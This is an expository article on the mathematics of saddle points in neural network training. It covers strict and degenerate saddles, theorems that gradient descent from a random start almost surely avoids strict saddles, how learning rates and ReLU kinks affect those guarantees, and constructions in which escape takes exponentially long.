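# Whether gradient descent escapes saddle points in neural network training, and how noise and initialisation change the answer

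## What is a saddle point, and why might training stop at one?

A saddle point of a function is a point where the slope is zero in every direction, but the function rises as you move away one way and falls as you move away another, like the seat of a riding saddle. Gradient descent trains a neural network by moving downhill on a function that has a great many saddle points. It uses the slope to choose each step, so it can stop at a saddle point, where the slope is zero, even though there are lower points nearby.

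### Training as descent

A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output. The formula contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. If the data is fixed, the loss depends only on the weights, so we can write it as L(w), where w is the list of all the weights. The language models in *Nothing from Something* (2026) are the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2, which is small by current standards. Each has 124 million weights, so its loss is a function of 124 million variables.

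A much smaller network will do for seeing how things work. Let it have two weights and multiply its input first by w₁ and then by w₂. Give it one training example, with input 1 and desired output 1, and take half the squared error as the loss:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever the product w₁w₂ equals 1, and it is ½ when both weights are zero.

The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent picks random starting weights (the initialisation) and then repeats one rule:

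w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales each step. Steps are also proportional to the gradient, so they shrink as the loss surface flattens. Where the gradient is exactly zero, the weights stop changing. Such a point is called a critical point, and it may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. The two-weight network has a critical point at w₁ = w₂ = 0. The slope with respect to w₁ is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, which is zero there, and the same holds for w₂. If both weights start at zero, they never change, even though other weights would give a loss of zero.

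Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would cost too much, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, a minibatch. The training runs in *Nothing from Something* took 98,000 steps, each on 480 samples of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), with AdamW, a relative of SGD that also rescales the step for each weight. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, write a step of SGD as

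w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηξ

where ∇L is the true gradient and ξ is the minibatch noise, the error that comes from looking at only a few examples. The noise averages to zero, and its variance falls in proportion to the size of the minibatch. Theorists often go the other way and remove the noise and the steps altogether. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the weights follow the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w).

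### Curvature, and two kinds of saddle

A zero gradient does not reveal which kind of critical point one has found. For that one needs the second derivatives of the loss, which make up a square table called the Hessian, with a row and a column for every weight. Each of its eigenvalues λ gives the curvature of the loss along one particular direction v, the matching eigenvector. Moving a small distance s from a critical point w* along v changes the loss by about

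L(w* + sv) − L(w*) ≈ ½λs²

so the loss bends upward where λ is positive and downward where λ is negative. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the usual test: all eigenvalues positive means a local minimum, all negative a local maximum, and a mixture of signs a saddle. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the two-weight network has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Moving both weights the same way lowers the loss, and moving them in opposite ways raises it. (For a network with 124 million weights the Hessian would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries, which is one reason why training relies on the gradient.)

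A critical point is a strict saddle if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue:

λ_min(∇²L(w*)) < 0

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The test above leaves out the case in which some eigenvalues are zero and none is negative. The loss may still fall from such a point, only more gently than any quadratic. This is a degenerate saddle, which many authors call non-strict. Along the way down it looks like

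L(w* + sv) − L(w*) ≈ −c·sᵏ, with c > 0 and k > 2.

Adding a third weight to the toy network produces a non-strict saddle at the origin. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2025) uses the resulting function, ½(xyz − 1)², as an example. Every second derivative is zero there, so the Hessian gives no descent direction. Yet setting all three weights to a small positive s lowers the loss from ½ to ½ − s³ + ½s⁶. With s = 0.01 the loss drops by about a millionth, compared with about a ten-thousandth for the same move in the two-weight network.

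Definitions of a strict saddle vary slightly. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) requires only a negative Hessian eigenvalue, so local maxima with downward curvature also count. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) also requires a positive eigenvalue. The wider definition works for studying escape, because these maxima also have a direction of descent. Mathematicians also call any critical point with a zero eigenvalue "degenerate", including some strict saddles. The narrower sense, which also requires that there be no negative eigenvalues, is the one that matters for escape.

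### A saddle in two dimensions

The simplest strict saddle is that of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − x₂² at the origin. Du, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, follow gradient descent on it with η = 1/4. The gradient is (2x₁, −2x₂), so one step does this:

x₁ ← x₁ − ¼·2x₁ = x₁/2

x₂ ← x₂ + ¼·2x₂ = 1.5x₂

Each step halves the first coordinate and multiplies the second by 1.5. Lee and colleagues give the general rule that, on a quadratic, each step multiplies the coordinate along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the eigenvalue. Here η is ¼ and the eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

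The function has no minimum, since it decreases without bound as x₂ grows. We treat it as a local approximation of a larger loss landscape, accurate while both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and count descent as having escaped once |x₂| reaches 1. Suppose descent starts at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10⁻⁶.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.0000076 | 0.00098 |
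| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.000058 | 0.00000095 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0033 | −0.000011 |
| 30 | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.19 | −0.037 |
| 34 | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.97 | −0.94 |

At step 35, x₂ passes 1. The loss falls quickly at first, stays within 0.001 of zero from step 5 to step 25, and then drops again. Someone watching only the loss could easily conclude during the flat stretch that training had finished.

If descent starts at x₂ = 10⁻¹², the escape takes 69 steps. It never escapes from a start at exactly x₂ = 0, because each step multiplies x₂ by 1.5, which leaves it at zero. Descent then converges to the saddle along the x₁ axis.

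Gradient descent stays near the saddle for ever only if it starts on the line x₂ = 0. That line has no area, so a start drawn at random from the square lands on it with probability zero. The same holds for functions that also have minima. Lee and colleagues give the example ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and where only starts on the x axis end at the saddle. More generally, with suitably small steps, a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle. Lee and colleagues proved this for gradient descent, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) proved it for a wider family of methods.

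Escape takes about ln(1/|x₂|) / ln(1.5) steps, rounded up, where |x₂| is the distance from that line. Starting ten times closer therefore adds a little under six steps, and starting at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ only doubles the total. The curvature matters much more. If the downward eigenvalue were −0.02 instead of −2, each step would multiply x₂ by only 1.005, and escape from 10⁻⁶ would take about 2,770 steps. The logarithm can also be large. Du and colleagues describe a long slope leading down to the saddle, along which x₂ halves at every step. After 1,000 such steps, x₂ has shrunk by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and growing back takes about 1,700 more.

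A small random push would shorten the wait. Suppose that at step 13, when the first run is closest to the saddle, something shifts x₂ by 0.01 in either direction. The run then escapes twelve steps later, at step 25. With the same push, the runs that start at 10⁻¹² and at exactly zero also escape at step 25. Perturbed gradient descent uses this principle by adding a small random displacement to the weights when the gradient is small. Minibatch noise can also push the weights, but its size and direction depend on the data and on where the weights are. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) accepts that plain gradient descent easily leaves strict saddles but questions whether strictness is enough under SGD.

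This arithmetic depends on the saddle being strict. The one-variable function x³ has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, and with η = 1/4 again, the update is x ← x − 0.75x². A start at −10⁻⁶, on the downhill side, needs about 1.3 million steps to reach −1, against 35 for the strict saddle. Furman and colleagues explain the difference. Near a strict saddle, the speed of departure is proportional to the distance from the saddle, so that distance grows exponentially and the wait grows only logarithmically with 1/s₀, where s₀ is the starting distance. Near a degenerate saddle, the speed is proportional to a higher power of the distance, and the wait grows like a power of 1/s₀. On the uphill side, descent from any x between 0 and 1 creeps toward zero and never gets past it. The starts that never escape therefore fill a whole interval for this function, and a random start can land there.

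### Three questions to keep apart

The worry about saddles in neural networks goes back largely to *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014), which extended a report by Pascanu and co-authors from the same year. Dauphin and colleagues argued, partly from experiments on small networks, that saddles surrounded by plateaus of high error could be mistaken for minima and were a bigger obstacle to training than bad local minima, which were commonly seen as the main one.

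That worry bundles together three questions, and evidence on one of them often passes for an answer to another.

Whether training ends at a saddle is a question about the limit of infinitely many steps. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) predicts that gradient descent will avoid saddles in realistic scenarios, and this holds for the strict saddle above from every starting point off the line.

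The escape time is the number of steps (or, for gradient flow, the continuous time) that training takes to leave a fixed neighbourhood of a saddle, such as the square in the example. This time can be very long even if training eventually escapes. Du and colleagues constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent from a random start eventually escapes every saddle, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables.

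A delay of 69 steps in a run of 98,000 is negligible, but a delay that outlasts the run affects the final network. As Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, training ends when the computing budget runs out, and the network lacks whatever it has not learned by then. What it lacks depends on the saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) studies plateaus during which a network sits near a saddle and computes something that a smaller network of the same design could compute. If training stops there, the extra units have added nothing to what the network computes. But the same designs can also train smoothly, without plateaus, from a different initialisation, and a saddle whose loss is already close to the minimum would do little harm even if training never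 left it.

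## Can gradient descent from a random start end at a strict saddle?

Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent with small steps from a random start has probability zero of ending at a strict saddle, but their theorem assumes conditions that most neural networks violate. Several groups have since proved versions with weaker conditions, nearly all using the same argument.

### The theorem and its assumptions

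Write one step of gradient descent as a map, g(w) = w − η∇L(w), which sends each setting of the weights to the next. Lee and colleagues assume that:

- the loss is twice continuously differentiable, so the Hessian exists everywhere and varies continuously;
- the gradient has a Lipschitz constant ℓ, meaning that ‖∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)‖ ≤ ℓ‖w − w′‖ for any two settings w and w′ (for a loss like this, no Hessian eigenvalue is then larger than ℓ in absolute value);
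- the learning rate is constant, with 0 < η < 1/ℓ;
- the start w₀ comes from a probability distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so it lands in any given set of zero volume with probability zero.

Then, for every strict saddle w*,

Pr(lim wₖ = w*) = 0

where wₖ stands for the weights after k steps. The limit in this formula hides a further condition. A run that cycles for ever or drifts off to infinity satisfies the statement too, without having found a minimum. To conclude that training ends at a local minimum, one also has to know that the run converges and that every saddle of the loss is strict.

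The 2016 paper covers any countable set of saddles, since countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, but networks usually have uncountably many. In a network of ReLU units, which output max(0, x), multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. A saddle where that unit has non-zero weights therefore lies on a curve of saddles. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* extends the result to such continuous families. Its general theorem also replaces the bound on η with a weaker requirement, that the derivative of the update map has a non-zero determinant everywhere. This theorem also applies to other methods, including ones that update only a few weights at each step.

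### Why the starts that fail have no volume

The proof first shows that g is invertible. If g(w) = g(w′), then w − w′ = η(∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)), and the right-hand side has length at most ηℓ‖w − w′‖. Since ηℓ < 1, this is possible only if w = w′. For every point y, there is also a w with g(w) = y, namely the w that minimises ½‖w − y‖² − ηL(w). This function has exactly one minimum because it is strongly convex when ηℓ < 1. The derivative of g is I − η∇²L(w). Its eigenvalues are 1 − ηλ, where λ ranges over the eigenvalues of ∇²L(w), and they are all positive, so the inverse map is differentiable too.

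The map g leaves a strict saddle where it is. Since the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue λ there, g stretches distances along the corresponding eigenvector by a factor 1 − ηλ > 1, as it did for x₁² − x₂², where only starts on the x₁ axis never left. The centre-stable manifold theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems, extends this to losses that aren't quadratic. By this theorem, there is a small ball B around the saddle, and a surface W through it, such that any point from which gradient descent never leaves B must lie on W. The surface has as many dimensions as the Hessian has zero or positive eigenvalues. At least one eigenvalue is negative, so W has at least one dimension fewer than the space of weights and therefore has zero volume.

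This is true because each step multiplies a point's distance from W, measured in the directions that g stretches, by at least some fixed factor above 1 while the point is in a small enough ball. A point that starts in the ball but not exactly on W therefore leaves the ball after finitely many steps, however close to W it starts.

Most runs start far from any saddle, so the argument then works backwards. If a run converges to w*, it stays in B from some step T onwards, so its position at step T lies on W. Its start therefore lies in the set of points that T steps carry onto W. This set has zero volume because W does, and because the inverse of g is differentiable and differentiable maps turn sets of zero volume into sets of zero volume. T differs between runs, but it has only countably many possible values, and a countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume.

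There can be uncountably many strict saddles, for example when they form curves. But each has its own ball, and by Lindelöf's lemma, countably many of these balls cover all the strict saddles. A run that converges to any strict saddle eventually stays inside one of these balls. The centre-stable theorem applies to every run that stays inside a ball, even if the run doesn't converge to the ball's centre. The starts that lead to strict saddles therefore lie in a countable union of sets with zero volume, and a random start avoids them all with probability one.

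### Learning rates above the limit

No learning rate η meets the condition η < 1/ℓ even for the two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², because no finite ℓ bounds the eigenvalues of its Hessian. At any minimum, where w₁w₂ = 1, these eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂². The larger one is 2 at (1, 1), about 100 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01). *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) reports that the condition almost never holds for neural networks, and that it fails, for example, for deep ReLU networks with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classification.

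Sometimes it is enough to use the value of ℓ on a region that gradient descent never leaves. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (Schaeffer and McCalla, 2019) does this for the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². Its curvature along y is 3y² − 1, which is unbounded but stays below 10 while |y| is less than about 1.9. A step with η = 1/10 from any point in that strip stays in the strip.

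Even a local bound does not seem to hold in real training. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, describe experiments by others in which the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ, stays near 2/η while the loss falls overall, though not at every step. In this regime, called the edge of stability, ηλ is about 2, twice what the proof allows.

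The backwards part of the proof can fail when the learning rate is large. Wherever some Hessian eigenvalue equals 1/η, the factor 1 − ηλ is zero, and g can map a region with positive volume onto a surface with zero volume. Schaeffer and McCalla give an example on the plane. Their function is ¼y² − x² for y below 10, with a strict saddle at the origin, and ¼y² + x² for y above 30, with a smooth transition in between. If η = ½ and descent starts anywhere with y ≥ 30, the first step sends x to exactly zero. After that, x stays at zero and y shrinks by a quarter at each step, so descent converges to the saddle. A random start has a nonzero probability of landing in that region. With η = 0.49, descent from that region no longer converges to the saddle from a random start, because the first step multiplies x by 0.02 instead of zero, and each step nearly doubles x once y is below 10.

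Schaeffer and McCalla proved that strict saddles are still avoidable for η up to 2/ℓ if the points where 1/η is a Hessian eigenvalue have zero volume and include no saddle. This condition is hard to check for a network. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) removes both the condition and the upper limit on η. It proves that, for any twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every η > 0, gradient descent from almost every start avoids the strict saddles, even if no ℓ exists.

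The new step in their proof uses the determinant of I − η∇²L(w), which is a polynomial in η for each fixed point w. It equals 1 at η = 0, so it is zero for only finitely many values of η. The pairs (w, η) where the determinant is zero, and g therefore flattens space, have zero volume among all pairs. So for almost every η, the points w where g flattens space also have zero volume, which is enough for the backwards argument. For saddles that are themselves such points, Musat and Boumal use a stronger form of the centre-stable theorem, from 1977, that does not require g to be invertible at the saddle.

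The guarantee that gradient descent from a random start avoids strict saddles holds for almost every learning rate η, but not for every η. One counterexample is a smooth function that equals ½(x₁² + x₂²) more than 2 units from the origin and ½(x₁² − x₂²) within 1 unit of it. With η = 1, a single step takes every start in the outer region exactly to the saddle at the origin. The exceptional learning rates depend on the loss, and so on the data, so picking one in practice would be a strange coincidence, and changing η slightly would fix it.

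### Schedules and line search

People usually lower the learning rate during training. If ηₖ, the learning rate at step k, tends to zero, the stretching factor 1 − ηₖλ tends to 1, so the usual centre-stable theorem, which needs a fixed factor above 1, no longer applies. Muşat and Boumal (2026) prove a replacement in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization*. It covers rates that decay as η₀/(k+1)^γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1, with or without an added cosine-shaped oscillation. The result again holds for almost every η₀ and does not require any ℓ.

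Their theorem requires the learning rates to add up to infinity. The function x₁² − x₂² shows why. If ηₖ = 1/(k+1)², each step multiplies x₂ by 1 + 2/(k+1)², and the product of these factors over infinitely many steps is only about 9.6. If a run starts at x₂ = 10⁻⁶, x₂ never reaches 10⁻⁵. The run converges to a point near the saddle where the gradient is not zero.

Unlike these schedules, which are fixed in advance, a line search chooses each learning rate by checking the loss. The common Armijo version tries a large value η̄ and shrinks it by a constant factor until a step with learning rate η lowers the loss by at least rη‖∇L(w)‖², where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The chosen rate depends on the current weights and can jump when the weights change slightly, so neither a single smooth map nor a preset sequence of maps describes the run. Musat and Boumal modify the search so that,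 when the gradient is small, it starts from the last learning rate it accepted instead of going back to η̄. If a run converges, its learning rate then eventually stops changing, and the constant-rate argument applies from that point on. Before that point, each step uses one map from a countable list, and for almost every η̄ the backwards argument works for all the maps on the list. They proved nothing for the unmodified search.

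### The kinks of ReLU networks

A network with a smooth activation function such as tanh, trained on squared error, has a twice continuously differentiable loss. A ReLU network does not, because the output of a unit has a kink where its input is zero, and at some saddles the Hessian does not exist.

In *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022) prove that gradient descent avoids most saddles for almost every learning rate and almost every starting point. They work in a setting where they can classify the critical points. The networks have one input from an interval, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output. The loss is the squared error integrated over the interval, and the target is a straight line. The difficult saddles are those where a unit's kink sits exactly at an end of the interval. For these, they replace the gradient with a smooth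 substitute that agrees with the true gradient along any run that converges to the saddle.

They also give a condition for reaching the best possible loss. Suppose the target is f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, and N = 10. Apart from networks in which some unit has zero input weight and zero bias, every critical point that is not a global minimum has a loss of 1/(12(n+1)⁴) for some even n between 0 and 10. These losses start at about 0.083, 0.0010 and 0.00013. At each such critical point, the network's output is a zigzag around the target line with n evenly spaced kinks, or a constant when n = 0. If a run converges to a loss below 1/(12·9⁴), or about 0.000013, then with probability one that loss is exactly zero. The theorem gives no such guarantee above that threshold, where training can fail because the loss has local minima at which every unit is switched off over the whole interval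 and the output is constant. Fitting a straight line with one input is far from practical training, so this result matters mainly because it shows that the method can handle kinks.

For deep networks, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved the part of the argument that works backwards from the saddle. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, any fixed data set, and activation functions made of analytic pieces (pieces that equal their own power series), such as ReLU. For almost every learning rate, the weights that one gradient step sends into any given zero-volume set also form a zero-volume set. The same holds for minibatch steps. Stacking functions with negligible kinks can produce a function whose kinks are not negligible, but they used the network's layered structure to rule this out. Together with the local argument, which needs smoothness only near the saddle,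 the theorem rules out convergence from a random start to any strict saddle of a deep ReLU network around which the loss is twice continuously differentiable. It does not cover saddles that lie on a kink.

### Starts and runs that the theorem does not cover

Drawing every weight from a Gaussian satisfies the theorem's assumption about the starting point, but some common initialisations do not. Many networks start with all their biases (the constants that each unit adds to its input) at exactly zero. These starting points occupy zero volume in the full weight space, so the theorem as stated does not apply to them, even though the other weights are random. Gradient descent may still avoid strict saddles from these points, but it can fail to do so from some other zero-volume sets. For example, if two hidden units in the same layer start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients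 and stay identical throughout training. The network then trains as if it had one fewer unit, and it can converge to a point that is a minimum for the smaller network but a strict saddle for the full one.

The assumption that the run converges is the least secure for neural networks. Lee and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee it. One is that the critical points are isolated and that the weights with loss below any given level form a bounded set. They expect the boundedness to hold in most machine learning applications. The two-weight network already violates both parts, because its loss is zero along the whole curve w₁w₂ = 1, which runs off to infinity. The other condition is the Łojasiewicz inequality,

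‖∇L(w)‖ ≥ m|L(w) − L(w*)|ᵃ, with m > 0 and 0 ≤ a < 1,

near each critical point w*. It prevents the slope from fading too quickly compared with the remaining drop in the loss. Every analytic loss satisfies it, and a run that stays bounded then converges. Under the modified line search, Musat and Boumal show that every run on an analytic loss either converges or leaves every bounded region.

Large constant learning rates can prevent convergence altogether. For networks without activation functions, trained on squared error, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar proved in 2024 that above some critical η, from almost every start, gradient descent converges to neither a saddle nor a minimum. A minimum repels nearby points when ηλ is greater than 2. In the two-weight network, even the flattest minima, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have an eigenvalue of 2, so the critical η is 1. With η = 1.1 and both weights starting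 at 0.5, the weights end up jumping between about 1.12 and 0.81 and the loss alternates between about 0.03 and 0.06, so the run never settles at the saddle at the origin or at a minimum. The theorem does not rule out runs that keep returning close to a saddle without converging to it.

### Degenerate saddles and time

All of these extensions still require the saddle to be strict. The function x³ has a degenerate saddle at zero that attracts a whole interval of starts, and the line search of Musat and Boumal does not prevent this. With η̄ at most 1/3, the line search accepts η̄ at every step, and the iterates converge to zero from any start between 0 and 1 − r. No general method is likely to do much better in the worst case. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* points out that finding a way down from a critical point with a degenerate Hessian is NP-hard in general, which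 means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For a run that converges, the theorems guarantee only a limit with zero gradient and no negative curvature, which could be a degenerate saddle or a minimum.

The theorems also don't limit how long the escape takes. The convergence rates that Lee and colleagues derive apply only to the final approach to a minimum, after gradient descent has left any saddles. In the earlier example, x₁² − x₂², with η = ¼ and a start drawn uniformly from the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, a fraction 1.5⁻ᵏ of the runs are still in the square after k steps. That is 1.7% after 10 steps and less than one in a million after 35. The theorem describes only the limit, where this fraction reaches zero, and it also holds for the function of Du and colleagues, on which gradient descent is exponentially slow.

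## How long can gradient descent without noise take to leave?

Without noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs can grow exponentially with the number of saddles it passes, even when every saddle is strict and the start is random. Du and colleagues proved this in 2017 using an artificial function. Gradient descent can also take exponentially long in some neural networks, but the known cases are deep networks with very narrow layers or unlucky starts.

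### A thin band and a long approach

Du and colleagues first give two easy ways to make gradient descent slow, both using the saddle of x₁² − x₂². One is to start in an extremely thin band around the line x₂ = 0. Each step multiplies x₂ by 1.5, so for gradient descent to take a million steps to leave from every point in the band, the band must reach no further than about 10⁻¹⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ from the line, which is closer than anyone would choose to start.

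The other way to get a long wait is to start far up the slope described earlier. Each step there covers one unit, so a wait of a million steps at the saddle requires a start about 585,000 units away. The wait is proportional to the distance, so it grows exponentially only if the distance does. Du and colleagues call both starts unnatural and unlikely in practice, and their main result avoids them.

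### How one wait lengthens the next

Suppose a function has two saddles in a row, followed by a minimum at (2, 2). The constants γ and L satisfy L > γ > 0 (in this section, L is not the loss). Near the first saddle, at (0, 0), the function is −γx₁² + Lx₂², so gradient descent leaves along x₁. Once x₁ reaches 1, the run is near the second saddle, at (2, 0), where the function is L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂² and gradient descent leaves along x₂.

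While the run is near the first saddle, each step of gradient descent does this:

x₁ ← (1 + 2ηγ)x₁

x₂ ← (1 − 2ηL)x₂

So x₂ shrinks for as long as x₁ grows, and x₂ is the coordinate that the run will need next. Suppose x₂ starts at b, between 0 and 1, and the run leaves the first saddle after t₁ steps. It leaves the second at step t₂, when x₂ has grown back to 1:

b(1 − 2ηL)^t₁ · (1 + 2ηγ)^(t₂ − t₁) ≥ 1

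Now take logarithms. Since ln(1 − 2ηL) ≤ −2ηL, ln(1 + 2ηγ) ≤ 2ηγ and ln b ≤ 0, the condition implies 2ηγ(t₂ − t₁) ≥ 2ηLt₁, which rearranges to

t₂ ≥ ((L + γ)/γ) · t₁

The learning rate has cancelled, so the factor applies however small the steps are.

A function with more coordinates can have more saddles in a row, each with its exit along a new coordinate. While the run is near one saddle, the coordinates for all later exits keep shrinking, so the total time grows by at least the same factor at every saddle. If L = 2γ, the factor is 3, and leaving the twentieth saddle takes at least 3¹⁹ (about 1.2 billion) times as long as leaving the first.

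For example, suppose γ = 1, L = 2, η = 1/8 and every coordinate starts at 0.5. Each step then increases a growing coordinate by 25% and halves a shrinking one.

| Saddle | Exit coordinate on arrival | Total steps when the run leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 86 |
| 4 | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 357 |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 1,470 |

The total here grows by a factor of about 4.1 per saddle, more than the guaranteed 3, and passes 1.7 million at the tenth. A run on a computer would never leave the sixth saddle, because the exit coordinate should be about 10⁻⁴⁴³ on arrival. This is smaller than any positive number in the usual 64-bit format, so the computer rounds it to zero.

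This delay comes from the chain of saddles rather than from any single one. *Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) shows that gradient descent leaves a neighbourhood of radius ε around a strict saddle in about log(1/ε) steps if a large enough part of its starting displacement lies along the downward directions. In the chain, the time spent near each saddle shrinks that part further before gradient descent reaches the next one.

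### From two saddles to a theorem

The function above jumps at the borders between its pieces. To make it smooth, Du and colleagues joined the pieces with polynomials of degree at most five, producing a bent tube with d saddles and one minimum in d dimensions. They then reflected the tube across every axis to form what they call an octopus, which has 2ᵈ arms, one for each choice of signs, and a minimum in each arm. They used a classical extension theorem to define the function on the whole space. This step may create new critical points, but gradient descent never reaches them because it never leaves the octopus.

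They construct a function whose size, gradient and Hessian have bounds that grow only polynomially with d. When gradient descent starts at a point drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and uses η ≤ 1/ℓ (where ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient), it stays, with probability one, at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Their proof uses γ = 1 and L = e ≈ 2.72, which for d = 20 gives at least 69 billion steps. Perturbed gradient descent needs only polynomially many steps on the same function.

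Every saddle in the tube is strict, with a Hessian eigenvalue of −2γ, and gradient descent eventually reaches a minimum. But Du and colleagues also show that for an exponential number of steps it does not even visit an approximate second-order stationary point, which is a point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature.

The start need not be uniform. The conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any distribution that puts at least that much probability on some cube, including Gaussian starts with independent coordinates. However, all the minima lie outside the cube of starts. Du and colleagues argue that this is common, because random starts in high dimensions concentrate in a thin shell that often does not contain the solution. They leave open whether gradient descent can be equally slow when a minimum lies inside the starting region, but they believe a similar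 construction would work.

They ran both methods on the function with d = 5 and d = 10, setting γ = 1, L to 1, 1.5, 2 or 3, and η = 1/(4L). The perturbed version could add a random displacement of up to e/100 ≈ 0.027 whenever the gradient was smaller than that. It was faster in all eight settings. For plain gradient descent, the flat stretches in the loss grew longer by a constant factor from one saddle to the next, and this factor increased with (L + γ)/γ. With perturbation, each stretch lasted roughly the same number of steps. These runs confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how often such functions come up.

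The time gradient descent takes can grow exponentially with the number of saddles it passes in sequence, even in two dimensions. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020) arranged n saddles like a staircase in the plane, with exits that alternate between right and up. The time is at least of order (L/γ)ⁿ. The factor is L/γ instead of (L + γ)/γ because each coordinate now shrinks only during the latest wait, not during all the earlier ones. In Zuo's simulation with nine saddles, rounding error eventually put plain gradient descent exactly on a centre line, where it stayed stuck. With Gaussian noise added at each step, it reached the minimum.

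### Functions with many saddles and short waits

A function can have exponentially many saddles without slowing gradient descent much. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018) studied the problem of finding a small set of building blocks such that each data point combines only a few of them. In n dimensions, their simplified objective has 2n minima, 2ⁿ maxima and exponentially many saddles. Gradient descent from a random start still gets close to a minimum in a number of steps that grows polynomially with n, and halving the allowed chance of failure adds only a constant number of steps.

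They explain this by the curvature around the set of starting points that lead to a saddle. In the tube, the function rises on either side of this set because of the term Lx₂², so runs approaching the second saddle drift towards the set and arrive with x₂ close to zero. In dictionary learning, the function falls on either side, so runs drift away from the set.

Phase retrieval is a similar case and closer to a neural network. The task is to recover a vector x from squared measurements (a·x)², which amounts to training a single neuron that squares its input. Chen, Chi and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (2018) that, with enough random Gaussian measurement vectors a, plain gradient descent reaches accuracy ε in about log n + log(1/ε) steps, where n is the number of unknowns. In their simulations with 100 to 1,000 unknowns, the error stayed nearly flat for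 a few tens of steps and reached five-digit accuracy within about 200. After the first few steps, the run moves steadily away from the saddles.

So the result of Du and colleagues would apply to a network only if training passed many saddles in sequence and its displacement along each saddle's escape direction shrank while it waited at the earlier ones. They note that gradient descent may still do well on functions with special structure.

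### Deep chains with one unit per layer

Gradient descent can also be exponentially slow for a different reason. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) studies networks without activation functions that have one unit per layer, so the output is the input times a product of D weights, where D is the depth. A typical loss is (w₁w₂⋯w_D + 1)², which is lowest when the product is −1. This is the two-weight network described at the start, with more layers and a negative target.

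One of the two common initialisations Shamir considered is Xavier, which draws every weight with mean zero and a variance that keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. With one unit per layer, that variance is 1, so a Gaussian weight has an average absolute value of about 0.8. The slope for each weight contains the product of all the others, and with 50 layers the average size of that product is below 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002. Shamir proved that, with probability exponentially close to one, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the number of layers to get within a constant of the lowest loss. This holds for learning rates up to an exponentially large limit.

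The other kind of start sets every weight close to 1, as in networks whose layers begin by passing their input on unchanged. The product starts near 1 and has to reach −1, so it must pass through zero. The weights all fall together at first, and once they are well below 1 their product is close to zero. If they are all equal, gradient flow takes a time of about 15 to bring them from 0.75 to 0.5 with 10 layers, 7,300 with 20 and 4.8 million with 30. Small differences between the weights eventually let one of them turn negative, and then the others grow and the loss falls. With a target of +1, the product would not have to pass through zero.

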